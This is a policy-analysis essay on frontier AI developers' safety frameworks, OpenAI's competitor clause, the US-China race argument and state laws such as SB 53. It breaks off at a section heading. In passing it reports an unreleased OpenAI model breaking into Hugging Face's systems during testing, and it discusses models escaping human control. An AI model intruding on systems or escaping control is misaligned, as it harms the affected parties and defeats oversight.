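Liability might make a law delay developers more than a framework with the same requirements. A developer that risks a lawsuit may do more than the law requires, especially if it can't tell what the law requires. Roberts complained that SB 1047 would have made developers liable under "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards". Lehane also objected to the "regulatory uncertainty" that some state liability rules create. If vague wording led developers to test for two months when one would be enough, the law would delay them a month longer than the framework.

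Clearer wording would avoid that extra month. Congress could also give companies a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they follow a set of steps. Hedger's privacy proposal includes one for companies that follow approved self-regulatory guidelines. Abiri notes that the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress passed reforms that included fees paid by drug companies. This is evidence that better procedures can make a legal review much faster, though having no review would be faster still.

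Companies can also face liability without any new AI law. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, told Amodei that developers had "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. And the lack of a penalty for breaking promises saves no time for a company that keeps them. Setting aside the extra work that vague wording causes, a framework slows a company less than an identical law only if the company sometimes skips what it promised to do.

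Another argument is that developers know more about AI than legislators do. Roberts called states "ill-equipped" to regulate a technology that changes quickly and affects national security. A company's engineers might design a two-week test that works as well as the month-long test in a clumsy statute. The company's framework would then provide the same safety in less time, but its test would still take two weeks.

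The need for expertise also supports giving the job to a technically capable federal agency. Sheehan points out that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has skilled staff who have already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing. Regulators can also learn from companies. Sheehan writes that Chinese officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 but came to understand the technology much better through years of meetings with companies. Another option is for companies to design the tests and for officials to check that they carry them out, though a company that knows best which test to run may still have a reason not to run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed his plan for pacing AI.

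Some safety steps also protect the American lead. If Chinese spies steal a model's weights, they could erase the six-month lead at once. Suppose the one-month step is better security that would certainly prevent a theft, and the chance of theft without it is 20 per cent. America's expected lead is then 4.8 months without the step (80 per cent of six) and five months with it. The step increases the expected lead whenever the chance of theft without it is above one in six. If the step only halved the chance of theft, that threshold would rise to about 29 per cent.

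This answers the delay version of the argument, because the step no longer reduces America's lead overall. But the answer covers only security, not other safety work such as testing for biological weapons risks. It also applies to laws as well as frameworks, since SB 1047 covered security too. For existing frameworks, the answer is weaker than one would conclude from the numbers, because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

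Amodei goes further and proposes using security and export controls to make room for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he claims that developers could coordinate one "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the worked example, coordination among American developers protects only their positions against each other. The national lead still falls to five months unless something also slows China. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against technology theft for this purpose. If these measures delayed Chinese developers by a month, the lead would return to six months, whether the American pause was voluntary or compulsory.

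### Rules that do not bind Chinese developers

OpenAI's point about enforcement is not a reason to prefer frameworks to state laws. DeepSeek has no duty to follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applies only to OpenAI, but a state could at least try to fine DeepSeek for what it sells in that state. If the objection is that a rule burdens American developers and leaves Chinese developers free, it applies to an American company's framework at least as strongly as to a state law.

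Governments can also respond when foreign companies avoid their rules. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes regulation as a repeated game in which governments start with narrow rules, companies comply or find a way around them, and governments then extend the rules to close the gaps. For example, Congress could bar a model from the American market if its developer skipped the required tests.

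OpenAI's Lehane proposed that the federal government coordinate global bans on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure". He also suggested that data centres in friendly countries might have to stop using Chinese models that violated privacy and created security risks. Few US states could do anything comparable, so the difficulty of enforcing state laws in China is a reason to prefer a federal rule that controls market access.

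Even a federal rule would have little effect on a Chinese company that was content to sell its models elsewhere. But Chinese developers have to follow their own government's rules. Since 2023, Sheehan writes, they have had to register public generative models and test them with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects. A model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent. The government's main aim is censorship, so these tests don't replace checks on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But they take time, and some companies initially waited several months for approval. The fourth premise of the delay version, that safety steps slow only American developers, is still true of a test for weapons risks that Chinese developers don't have to run. But Chinese developers still face delays from their own government's tests.

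### The case on each side

R Street makes one of the strongest cases for treating voluntary standards differently from law. It argues that regulators should enforce existing laws, including consumer protection and civil rights law, and use voluntary standards for new problems, rather than treat innovators as "guilty until proven innocent" of harms that have not happened. R Street also suggested a "learning period moratorium" on new AI rules at the federal, state and local levels if Congress did not override state AI laws altogether. This position is consistent, and it explains why someone might oppose even a single, well-written federal law but welcome company frameworks.

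The reasons would be much the same if China had no AI industry. R Street says competition with China makes pro-innovation policy more important, but doesn't explain why a voluntary delay would help China less than a compulsory one.

Sacks has used the race argument against government rules while accepting that companies may slow themselves down. Abiri quotes a January 2025 post in which Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In September 2026, Sacks told Amodei that he supported a company's decision to slow down if its unreleased models were frightening enough, and that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". China would be no more likely to copy Anthropic's pause than Biden's order. Sacks can hold both views if he expects only one or two developers to pause, since the rest would maintain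 the national lead. The views are harder to reconcile if all developers pause together, as Amodei was proposing.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took a similar position that month. He warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, but wanted to meet industry leaders to agree on safeguards. If all the leading developers adopted those safeguards, they would affect the American lead just as much as if Congress had required them. Amodei also noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support, so a fully voluntary slowdown might not be possible.

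Trump has applied the argument more widely. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful models thirty days before their release. According to Sheehan, he had cancelled the signing of an earlier version, which allowed ninety days, because he did not want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. If that version was also voluntary, as Sheehan's account implies, Trump was objecting to the delay itself. In September he rejected the developers' own call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". His position is closer to the delay version of the argument as written, and it makes a framework that holds back a leading model hard to justify.

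Critics of the race argument mostly attack its premises, and their objections can support both laws and developers' own frameworks. Sheehan argues that China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States during that time. His example refutes the claim that a country can't both regulate AI and compete, but it doesn't show how fast China would have advanced without the rules. Sheehan attributes much of that progress to China's researchers and engineering resources. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules before they took effect, so Chinese officials were apparently worried about slowing their developers too.

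*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes a different premise, finding that China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. If China isn't racing, a month's delay matters much less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race, so Americans could cause the race they fear.

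Abiri's main objection is that an AI lead doesn't last. On one popular ranking, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent in about a year. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety for an advantage that will soon disappear. But someone who believes in the race could reply that each month matters more when the lead is short, since a month is half of a two-month lead but only a sixth of a six-month one.

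Which of them is right depends on whether the race has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it has one only if the winner gains enough power to dominate everyone else. In that case a month's delay could decide the outcome, whereas in a race with no finish line a country that falls a month behind can catch up later. They argue that racing would be a mistake even if there is a finish line, because it makes war and loss of control over AI more likely. Developers that expect AI to soon be powerful enough to settle the race therefore have the most reason to apply the delay version of the argument to their own frameworks.

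## What do the frameworks themselves say about less careful competitors?

OpenAI's framework lets the company weaken a safeguard if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable protection. The conditions for doing so are stricter than those OpenAI proposed for overriding state laws. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Neither company refers to China in these passages.

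### How OpenAI's clause works

A competitor clause in a safety framework lets the company change its safeguards because of what rival developers do. OpenAI included one in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, about a month after the company asked the White House for relief from state laws. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

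OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has Critical capability if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well.

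OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires if all of the following are true:

1. Another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability.
2. That developer has not put comparable safeguards in place.
3. OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed both facts.
4. OpenAI judges that changing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
5. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
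6. OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

The change can only affect the area where the rival was careless. If a rival released an unprotected model that was very good at hacking, OpenAI could not use that as a reason to relax its safeguards against biological weapons.

OpenAI reasons about marginal risk, the risk its own model adds to what already exists. Suppose weaker safeguards would let ten more people get help with a biological weapon from an OpenAI model. If a rival's model could already give six of them the same help, the change would add four people to the number who could get it, and if the rival's model could help all ten, it would add none. OpenAI did not say how large an increase would count as meaningful.

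Unlike the race argument, the clause does not depend on OpenAI's position in the race. It would not apply if a careful rival overtook OpenAI, however far ahead the rival was, but it could apply if a company well behind OpenAI released a High model without protection.

OpenAI also required much more evidence in this clause than in its lobbying. If it had applied the clause's conditions to its request for preemption, it would have had to confirm that a Chinese developer had built a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and show that removing the state laws would not meaningfully increase the risk.

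OpenAI could reply that preempting a state law wouldn't necessarily make its models less safe, because its own framework would stay in place. That is a reasonable answer for a company whose framework is at least as strict as the law, but it doesn't work for every developer that would benefit from preemption. xAI's draft framework at the time, for example, had no conditions for halting anything.

### How rivals affect OpenAI's routine decisions

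OpenAI also takes rivals into account when it decides whether an ordinary release is safe enough. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. Among other factors, the group must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes any public evidence of how well rivals have protected their models.

OpenAI did not repeat the clause's conditions for this review. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because a rival's model had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI might not announce the adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments and information about the safeguards on High models, but it may redact or summarise them. It may intend the clause to apply whenever a rival's conduct affects the outcome, but it did not write that into the framework.

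Rivals have less influence on whether a model counts as dangerous. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model to what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. A model that gives a novice meaningful help therefore counts as High even if several rival models already give the same help. Without a fixed baseline, a model could look harmless because other companies had already released similar ones.

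### Self-improvement is the hardest case

The framework and the race argument conflict most over AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to speed up research so much that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks.

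OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. At five times the 2024 pace, a one-month halt would lose it as much progress as five months of work in 2024 produced. Anyone who believes the delay version of the race argument should find this the most objectionable promise in the framework, because OpenAI would have to stop when it was moving fastest.

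If a Chinese developer had already reached the same level without safeguards, OpenAI could consider relaxing its own. But the reasoning about marginal risk works badly for loss of control. A person who can misuse one unprotected model may have little need for a second, whereas a model that escapes its developer's control can do harm whether or not another model has escaped too. If two such models each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 per cent.

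So the requirement not to increase overall risk should usually prevent OpenAI from using the clause in this case. But OpenAI's wording does not distinguish between a person misusing a model and a model acting on its own.

### Does the clause cover Chinese developers, and has OpenAI used it?

The clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer" without limiting where that developer is based, so it covers Meta and xAI as well as DeepSeek. OpenAI treated Chinese companies as a special case in its lobbying, but the clause applies equally to a careless American rival.

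DeepSeek's R1 would probably not have met the conditions. Anthropic's early tests suggested that R1's safeguards were weak, but not that the model was capable enough to threaten national security. OpenAI would have needed evidence that R1 had High capability.

If DeepSeek published the weights of a later model, OpenAI could check it fairly easily by downloading and testing it. Confirming what a Chinese developer had built for internal use would be much harder. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the revision, describes the clause as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released.

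OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. It wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that doesn't know its rivals' standards can't rigorously confirm that they are lower. OpenAI gave this uncertainty as a reason for shared standards and did not claim that it justified weaker safeguards.

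The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that rivals have had no effect on OpenAI's safeguards, because the Safety Advisory Group can consider rivals' releases in its routine reviews without any announcement.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. It has no clause that explicitly allows OpenAI to lower this standard because a competitor has done so. Competitors could still influence the result, because OpenAI may use market analyses and lessons from other deployed models when it assesses risk.

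OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside this document. If it weakened a safeguard under the competitor clause, it would still have to keep its commitments in the other framework.

### Google DeepMind's doubts about acting alone

Google DeepMind makes a broader claim about rivals but doesn't say what it would do about them. In version 3 of its framework, dated 22 September 2025, it calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good". A public good benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute to it, so each company has an incentive to leave the work to others.

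Google DeepMind also says that some safeguards lose much of their social value if developers do not apply them broadly, and that its own adoption of them would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It kept this statement in version 3.1 of its framework, in April 2026.

This is not quite a competitor clause, because Google DeepMind does not say in the passage that it will weaken a safeguard if others refuse to adopt it. It says separately that it may change its approach as it learns more about future models. If the company did relax a safeguard because of a rival, it could cite the passage as justification, but the passage does not commit it to verify the rival's conduct, announce the change or remain safer than the rival.

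The claim is right about some safeguards. If five equally capable models can help someone build a weapon and one is unprotected, that person will use the unprotected one, and the safeguards on the other four achieve little. But if Google DeepMind has the most capable model, protecting it denies attackers help that they can't get elsewhere. Preventing its model from escaping human control is also useful whatever its rivals do.

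The argument also gives Google a reason to support binding rules. If a safeguard works only when every developer adopts it, a voluntary standard fails if one declines. Yet in March 2025 Google asked for voluntary federal tests and guidelines, along with preemption of state laws on frontier models. A mandatory federal standard would have come closer to the universal adoption that Google DeepMind's framework calls for.

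The condition in Google's framework covers "all relevant organisations", but an American law would not bind developers that operate only in China. Google's request for governments to agree on risk thresholds internationally was therefore consistent with that condition. Google's preference for voluntary standards in the United States is harder to reconcile with the framework.

Anthropic also designed its policy with other developers in mind. It wrote that the governance of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and "exportable" implies that others could adopt the same approach. It wanted safeguards to match the danger of each model, so that they would protect the public "without unnecessarily hindering progress". Anthropic thus accepted that needless delay is harmful, but not that the harm from delay always outweighs the safety gained.

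Its lobbying was consistent with this. The compulsory testing it had suggested to the White House would also have applied to its less careful American rivals, whereas they could choose whether to adopt a voluntary policy.

The table compares the passages in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal with rivals.

| Passage | What brings it into play | Limit on weakening safeguards | Duty to disclose | China named? |
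|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause, April 2025 | A rival has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has confirmed it | No meaningful increase in overall risk; OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival | Yes: acknowledge the change and share supporting information | No |
| OpenAI's routine review of safeguards, April 2025 | Rivals have deployed models that cross OpenAI's thresholds | Remaining risk must be "sufficiently" minimised | General reporting on major deployments, with redactions allowed | No |
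| Google DeepMind's statement on industry adoption, versions 3 and 3.1 | None specified | None specified | None specified | No |

### What the revisions changed

OpenAI kept its framework throughout its lobbying campaign but changed much of the content in April 2025. The table compares version 2 with the December 2023 original.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four graded categories | Outside the framework, under other company policies | Looser |
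| Nuclear and radiological threats | Graded with chemical and biological threats | A research category, without High and Critical thresholds | Looser |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | A category of its own, with specific thresholds | More precise |
| Models that replicate themselves or act alone for long periods | Part of model autonomy | Research categories | Looser for now |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Grade the model again with its safeguards on; release at medium or below | Assess each safeguard separately; release if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed |
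| Safety drills | Part of the framework | A lower priority, in favour of continuous adversarial testing | Looser on drills |

OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the challenges need a society-wide response. It still bans using its products to manipulate political views. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made compulsory testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

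In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that persuasion needs a wider response but thought OpenAI should still track it. The 2023 framework would have rated a model critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests or character. A model that persuasive could plausibly do severe harm, so OpenAI's new definition does not obviously exclude persuasion.

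The change in how OpenAI evaluates safeguards is harder to classify. OpenAI called its old method, which repeated capability tests on the protected model, "flawed". A model can refuse every dangerous question in a test and still answer once someone finds a jailbreak, so examining each safeguard separately could reveal more. But the old rule produced a grade that outsiders could compare with a fixed limit, while the new one depends on whether OpenAI's leaders consider the risk small enough.

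*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new text, found the overall structure more sensible. It also welcomed the attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, which the 2023 version barely covered. Its main criticism was that OpenAI did not say how certain it must be that a safeguard works. The review concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

This weakness affects the competitor clause too. If OpenAI has not said how much protection it normally requires, outsiders will struggle to tell when it has lowered the requirement.

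Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added detail and earlier checks. In version 3, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the capability levels that require the strictest treatment and explained more fully how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Sharper definitions could cover fewer models or more, so the announcement alone does not show that the framework became stricter overall.

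Version 3.1 tightened the framework more clearly. It introduced lower capability levels, at which the company begins to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes critical. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind therefore promised more on its own despite its statement about industry adoption.

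Anthropic revised its policy twice in the spring of 2025, as versions 2.1 and 2.2, but kept its central rule for releasing a model. If it had upgraded the safeguards, it also had to check that the model didn't need even stricter ones. That policy lasted until version 3.0 in February 2026.

OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework again in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company wrote that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. During testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

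The immediate changes made OpenAI's practice stricter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more computing. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet, so it is unclear whether it will keep the competitor clause.

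### Does a competitor clause invite a race to the bottom?

Fortune reported that critics immediately objected to OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. It sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology.

One careless company could lead other developers to lower their standards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a careless rival at two. If OpenAI only had to stay safer than the rival, it could fall to three. Another developer with the same clause could do the same. Both would have given up most of their protection while remaining more careful than the rival.

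OpenAI anticipated this objection and wrote that it would remain more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The example shows that this promise isn't enough, because it only keeps OpenAI above the worst company. The ban on meaningfully increasing the overall risk does more to prevent the decline. If falling from eight to three would help even a few attackers who couldn't use the rival's model, OpenAI should not do it.

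Much therefore depends on who judges the risk. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group. The board can reverse that decision, and one of its committees can review it. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion but does not have to. Public acknowledgement would at least let others challenge the company's judgement, though they might not see all the evidence behind it.

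One argument for such a clause is that it lets the public hold OpenAI to conditions stated in advance. Without it, OpenAI could still respond to a careless rival by quietly changing its rules, since it can revise its framework whenever it likes. But it can also revise the conditions, and a company under enough pressure to want weaker safeguards may want a weaker clause too.

By November 2026, OpenAI was arguing for shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a competitive disadvantage. If every leading developer met the same standard, none of them would give OpenAI grounds to use the clause. But if the standard covered only American companies, OpenAI could still use the clause in response to a careless developer in China.

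## How did developers respond when laws made their frameworks compulsory?

Anthropic supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI lobbied against the bill and warned the state's governor that inconsistent state rules would benefit China. By June 2026, OpenAI supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and Google was proposing compulsory frameworks nationwide.

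SB 53 lets each company decide how strict its framework is, so a company that already follows its own framework loses little time by obeying the law. It must file some extra reports and could be fined, but it has already accepted the delay its framework causes. If it opposes the law, it is objecting mainly to the legal obligation.

### The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, with no federal safety standard to replace those laws. The ban would have prevented states from requiring developers to keep their frameworks, though developers could still have kept them voluntarily.

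Anthropic lobbied against the ban, according to a comparison of company positions by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Amodei argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards. The institute lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as supporters of preemption that year, but its evidence is mainly what they had told the White House in March, which doesn't show that they wanted this particular ban. The institute also interprets Meta's complaint about fragmented state laws as a request for preemption, though press accounts of Meta's submission had not reported such a request.

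The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Anthropic's reply to the AI Action Plan

Three weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". The plan advised against sending federal AI funding to states with burdensome AI rules, but said the government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

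Anthropic replied the same day. It welcomed the plan's support for data centres, for research into how AI models work, and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It mainly regretted that the plan did little about transparency, and wanted leading developers to report publicly on their safety testing, ideally under a single national standard. It shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws, but opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government failed to.

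Anthropic also denied that its safeguards had held it back. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and wrote that "far from slowing innovation" such protections help it build better systems. If that is true, the delay version of the race argument, which assumes that safety steps slow development, fails for these safeguards. But Anthropic didn't say how long the work took or what its engineers could have done instead.

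Anthropic did use the race argument about chips. The administration had just reversed course to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. Anthropic objected that the sales would ease China's shortage of AI chips, because no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how much computing a model can do while it works on an answer. Anthropic was again asking the government to slow China down, and it did not treat American transparency rules as a handicap.

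### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

While California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the European Union's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as CAISI. OpenAI made the request in a letter to Governor Newsom dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

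OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to working with CAISI on testing, so it would have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication, since the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. But if the two sets of requirements are nearly the same, a company that meets one should need little extra work to meet the other, and if they differ a lot, meeting one is a poor substitute for meeting the other. The extra work is mostly paperwork, such as reporting the same test twice in different formats, and California could have reduced it by accepting the European documents.

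Unlike SB 53, an agreement to let CAISI test a model for national security risks doesn't oblige a company to publish a framework or follow it, so it is a weaker substitute for the law. Lehane wrote that bodies such as CAISI can run tests that a state can't, including ones that need sensitive information and national security expertise, which is a good reason to want federal testing.

In the letter, Lehane repeated OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and gain from the burden on their American rivals. He also compared the situation to the Space Race, asking Newsom to imagine California's aerospace industry facing regulations that impeded rapid innovation. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) said a patchwork of state laws could "slow innovation without improving safety". Neither text estimates how much a law like SB 53 would slow a company that already had a framework,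 and such a law probably would not have slowed OpenAI much.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *California § 22757.12*, on Counsel Stack, requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

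The framework has to cover subjects familiar from Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment, and risks from models used only inside the company. But the law sets no standard for any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill just before it passed, calls this a "very light-touch approach". A company has to say whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in one incident.

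The table compares a framework that a company adopts voluntarily with one that SB 53 covers.

| Subject | Voluntary framework | Framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to have one | Company decides | Compulsory for large developers |
| Strictness of thresholds and safeguards | Company decides | Company decides |
| Revising it | At any time | At any time, but the company must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days |
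| Breaking it | No penalty specific to frameworks | Civil penalty of up to $1 million |
| Serious incidents | Company decides whether to tell the authorities | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Risks from internal use | Company decides what to share | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
| Employees who report violations | Company policy | Legal protection for staff responsible for safety risks |

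SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but still lets the company weaken it. Suppose a framework promises two months of testing before each release. If a rival gets close, the company can shorten the promise to one month, publish the change and explain it. It breaks the law only if it keeps the two-month promise but tests for one month. None of the duties the committee lists would prevent OpenAI from keeping its competitor clause.

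The law could lead companies to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to break than an exact one. It discourages this by requiring companies to publicly explain changes to their frameworks and by banning materially misleading statements about compliance, though the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest companies that the main duties cover, those with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A company under commercial pressure might choose to pay it, so the law works largely through publicity and through employees who can safely report a broken promise.

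### Who supported SB 53 and who fought it

Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, presented SB 53 as a way to hold companies to what they had already said. A California State Senate press release said the bill "codifies" voluntary safety commitments made by developers including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September and agreed with that description. It would have preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI would advance before Washington reached consensus. It also argued that, without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete with one another. Anthropic mentioned America's AI leadership only in its closing sentence, as something good policy should maintain.

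SB 53 was easier for Anthropic to support because it was mild. The bill did not ban the release of dangerous models, and Anthropic contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Even so, Anthropic wanted legislators to build on the bill. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, asked that developers give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as AI advances. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which Anthropic published that December, praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures.

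Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to amendments from the previous week.

Legislators had already conceded much to the bill's opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed most incidents that cause no harm from the reporting rules. None of these changes affected how long a developer had to test a model before releasing it. The opponents were concerned about who the law covered, what companies had to disclose and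 how the state could punish them.

Meta belongs to CCIA, but a trade group's position is not necessarily that of every member, and the committee's analysis lists no position for Meta. OpenAI itself lobbied against SB 53 before supporting it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

### The European code of practice

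The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework and follow it.

OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's list of signatories also includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its objections, that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act requires, do not depend on competition with China.

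Six of the seven American developers in the earlier comparison accepted framework duties in Europe, even though those duties do not apply to a Chinese developer that sells nothing there. This shows that they could tolerate such duties, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted them, because any company that serves European customers has to obey the AI Act whether or not it signs.

Before the Act passed, Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied in 2022 and 2023 against strict duties for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute reports that Google and Meta argued the rules would hinder innovation, and that OpenAI thought models like GPT-4 should face strict duties only when someone adapted them for a specific use. These developers were therefore resisting binding rules well before DeepSeek released R1.

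### Trump's order against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

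The administration kept trying to override state AI laws in 2026. In March it published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

xAI went to court itself. It sued over Colorado's Act, as did the Justice Department, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suit is the clearest sign of xAI's hostility to any state AI law, but it tells us little about compulsory frameworks, which were not the subject of Colorado's Act. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had publicly supported the much stricter SB 1047 in 2024.

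The White House opposed HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The word "unfixable" suggests that the administration objected to more than particular burdens, which legislators could have amended.

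### New state laws and OpenAI's change of position

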